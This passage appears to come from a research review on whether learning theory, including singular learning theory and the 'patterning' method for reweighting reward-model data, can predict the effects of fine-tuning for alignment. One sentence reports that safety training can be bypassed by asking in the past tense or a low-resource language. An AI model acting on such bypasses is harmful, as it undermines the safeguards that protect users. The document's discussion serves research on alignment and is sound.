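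Simon and colleagues list ten open problems that they expect to be resolved within a decade. Fine-tuning appears in none of them, and reinforcement learning appears only in the first, as a possible application of solvable models of deep nonlinear learning. Solutions to several would still help with the six requirements, especially a theory of natural data and a formal definition of features.

A more serious mismatch is that learning mechanics aims for average-case predictions of coarse statistics, while alignment often depends on rare events. A behaviour that appears once in 10,000 responses has almost no effect on the average loss, but it may be the one that matters for alignment.

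### Doubts and replies

Critics often object that the models theorists can solve are too primitive to explain language models. Simon and colleagues reply that partial theories of the building blocks are already useful, and they cite the scaling of learning rates and methods for tracing behaviour back to training data. *Quick paper review*, a response on the forum LessWrong, finds these applications weak. It argues that the theory has mostly explained facts that were already known, and that researchers can find the scaling rules by experiment or derive them from toy models. This criticism is fair for much of the theory of fine-tuning, though the CHES score is an exception.

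Commenters on the review also debated whether the field needs a theory of data instead. One pointed out that writing Ruby is obviously more like writing Python than like designing a jet turbine, yet it is unclear how to establish this from the loss functions alone. Off-target effects raise the same problem because they depend on which tasks the model treats as similar. The reviewer replied that a theory of data would not be enough by itself, because generalization also depends on the network and the training procedure.

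Learning mechanics may also be too low-level to explain the goals and personality that alignment is concerned with. Simon and colleagues compare learning mechanics to physics, interpretability to biology and the study of a model's behaviour to psychology, and expect all three to be necessary. According to the review, there is no hope that learning mechanics will reveal the algorithm inside a particular network or provide a tool for auditing one. But it could still be combined with interpretability. Researchers could use interpretability to measure a direction associated with a harmful persona, then use a theory of training to calculate how a dataset would move the model along it. The kernel illustration of emergent misalignment does that calculation with invented numbers.

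For a single run and a behaviour that is easy to elicit, fine-tuning the model and testing the result is more reliable than any theory now available. Theory could contribute most where tests fail, as with behaviours too rare to sample or abilities that the model retains but no longer shows. Biderman and colleagues accept that immediate safeguards are often necessary, but argue that fixes made without understanding are brittle. They cite the damage from harmless fine-tuning data, and point out that users can get around safety training by asking for harmful information in the past tense or in a language with little training data.

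Finally, AI systems may work out the theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think people and AI are more likely to make the breakthroughs together, and they argue that human overseers will need a theory they can understand. Biderman and colleagues warn that automated research could produce better models without producing understanding. The tests would be the same whoever develops the theory, because people can compare a forecast with the outcome of a training run even if they can't follow how the forecast was derived.

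### A rival programme: singular learning theory

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, studies the shape of the loss around a solution instead of the path that training takes to it. Its central quantity is the local learning coefficient $\lambda$. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) explains that the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum shrinks like $\epsilon^\lambda$. For a single weight $w$, $\lambda$ is 1/2 when the loss is $w^2$ and 1/4 when the loss is $w^4$, which is flatter at the bottom. A lower coefficient means that the data constrain fewer directions.

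Munn and Wei (2024), in *A Bayesian Model Selection Criterion for Selecting Pretraining Checkpoints*, apply this to fine-tuning. They score a checkpoint by its free energy, which is low when many nearby weights do well on the new task. For $m$ examples it is approximately

$$F\approx mK+\lambda\log m,$$

where $K$ is the lowest loss on the new task near the checkpoint. Suppose one checkpoint has $K=0.010$ and $\lambda=5$, and another has $K=0.012$ and $\lambda=2$. With 1,000 examples their scores are about 45 and 26, so the second is better despite its higher loss. With 100,000 examples they are about 1,058 and 1,223, and the first is better.

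The new task is often unknown during pretraining, so Munn and Wei use the free energy on the pretraining data as a substitute. They prove that this quantity bounds the free energy on the new task if the two data distributions are related closely enough. In experiments, checkpoints with lower pretraining free energy transferred better, and free energy correlated with transfer more strongly than other pretraining measures did. But the fine-tuning left the lower layers mostly frozen, and the criterion predicts only how well a checkpoint will adapt, not what side effects fine-tuning will have.

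Wang and colleagues use the theory to choose training data. They define the susceptibility of a benchmark loss $\phi$ to a training pair $z$ as

$$\chi_z=-\text{Cov}\big[\phi(w),\;\ell_z(w)-L(w)\big],$$

where $\ell_z$ is the loss on that pair, $L$ is the average training loss, and the covariance is over weights $w$ near the trained model that also fit the data. It measures how the benchmark loss would respond if the pair counted for slightly more. Near a minimum with invertible curvature matrix $H$, it is proportional to $-\nabla\phi\cdot H^{-1}\nabla\ell_z$, which is the neural tangent kernel's inner product of gradients with the inverse curvature inserted. In large networks $H$ has many directions with almost no curvature, so the researchers estimate the covariance by sampling weights.

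The method, called patterning, inverts this relationship. *Patterning* (2026) introduced it in small transformers, where reweighting tokens changed how a particular internal circuit formed. In the larger experiment, Wang and colleagues tried to reduce the reward model's preference for long, formatted answers. They specified how they wanted the losses to change, computed a weight for each of 74,508 preference pairs, and retrained the model. Accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% where style favoured the bad answer and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% where style favoured the good answer, a trade-off they had built into the target. The same weights also reduced the bias in a smaller and a larger model of the same family.

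This comes closer to designing fine-tuning than any of the solvable models do, but the theory did not determine how strong the intervention should be. The theory is valid for small changes to the data, and the changes here were large enough to give 5.3% of the pairs negative weights, which Wang and colleagues handled by swapping the preferred and rejected answers. They chose the target and the strength by trying several settings.

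There is also a gap between the theory and ordinary training. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) notes that most results in singular learning theory concern Bayesian inference, which averages over all weights according to how well they fit the data. Gradient descent finds one set of weights, which may not be among the most probable. The improvement after ordinary retraining suggests that the method worked here despite this gap, but it does not show that the theory would predict the size of the change.

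The intervention also had a large off-target effect. Some benchmark prompts touch on safety but should be answered. When the good answer to such a prompt was longer or more formatted, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Wang and colleagues traced most of this fall to a small class of training pairs in which the rejected response was a short refusal, and an ablation confirmed this. The target combined the losses for all subjects, so the calculation did not distinguish these prompts from the rest. Separate losses for them would have allowed at least a first-order estimate of the damage before retraining. A second target, which separated five subjects, raised overall accuracy on the benchmark by 1.7 points but lowered accuracy by 4.3 points on another benchmark whose losses the target did not include.
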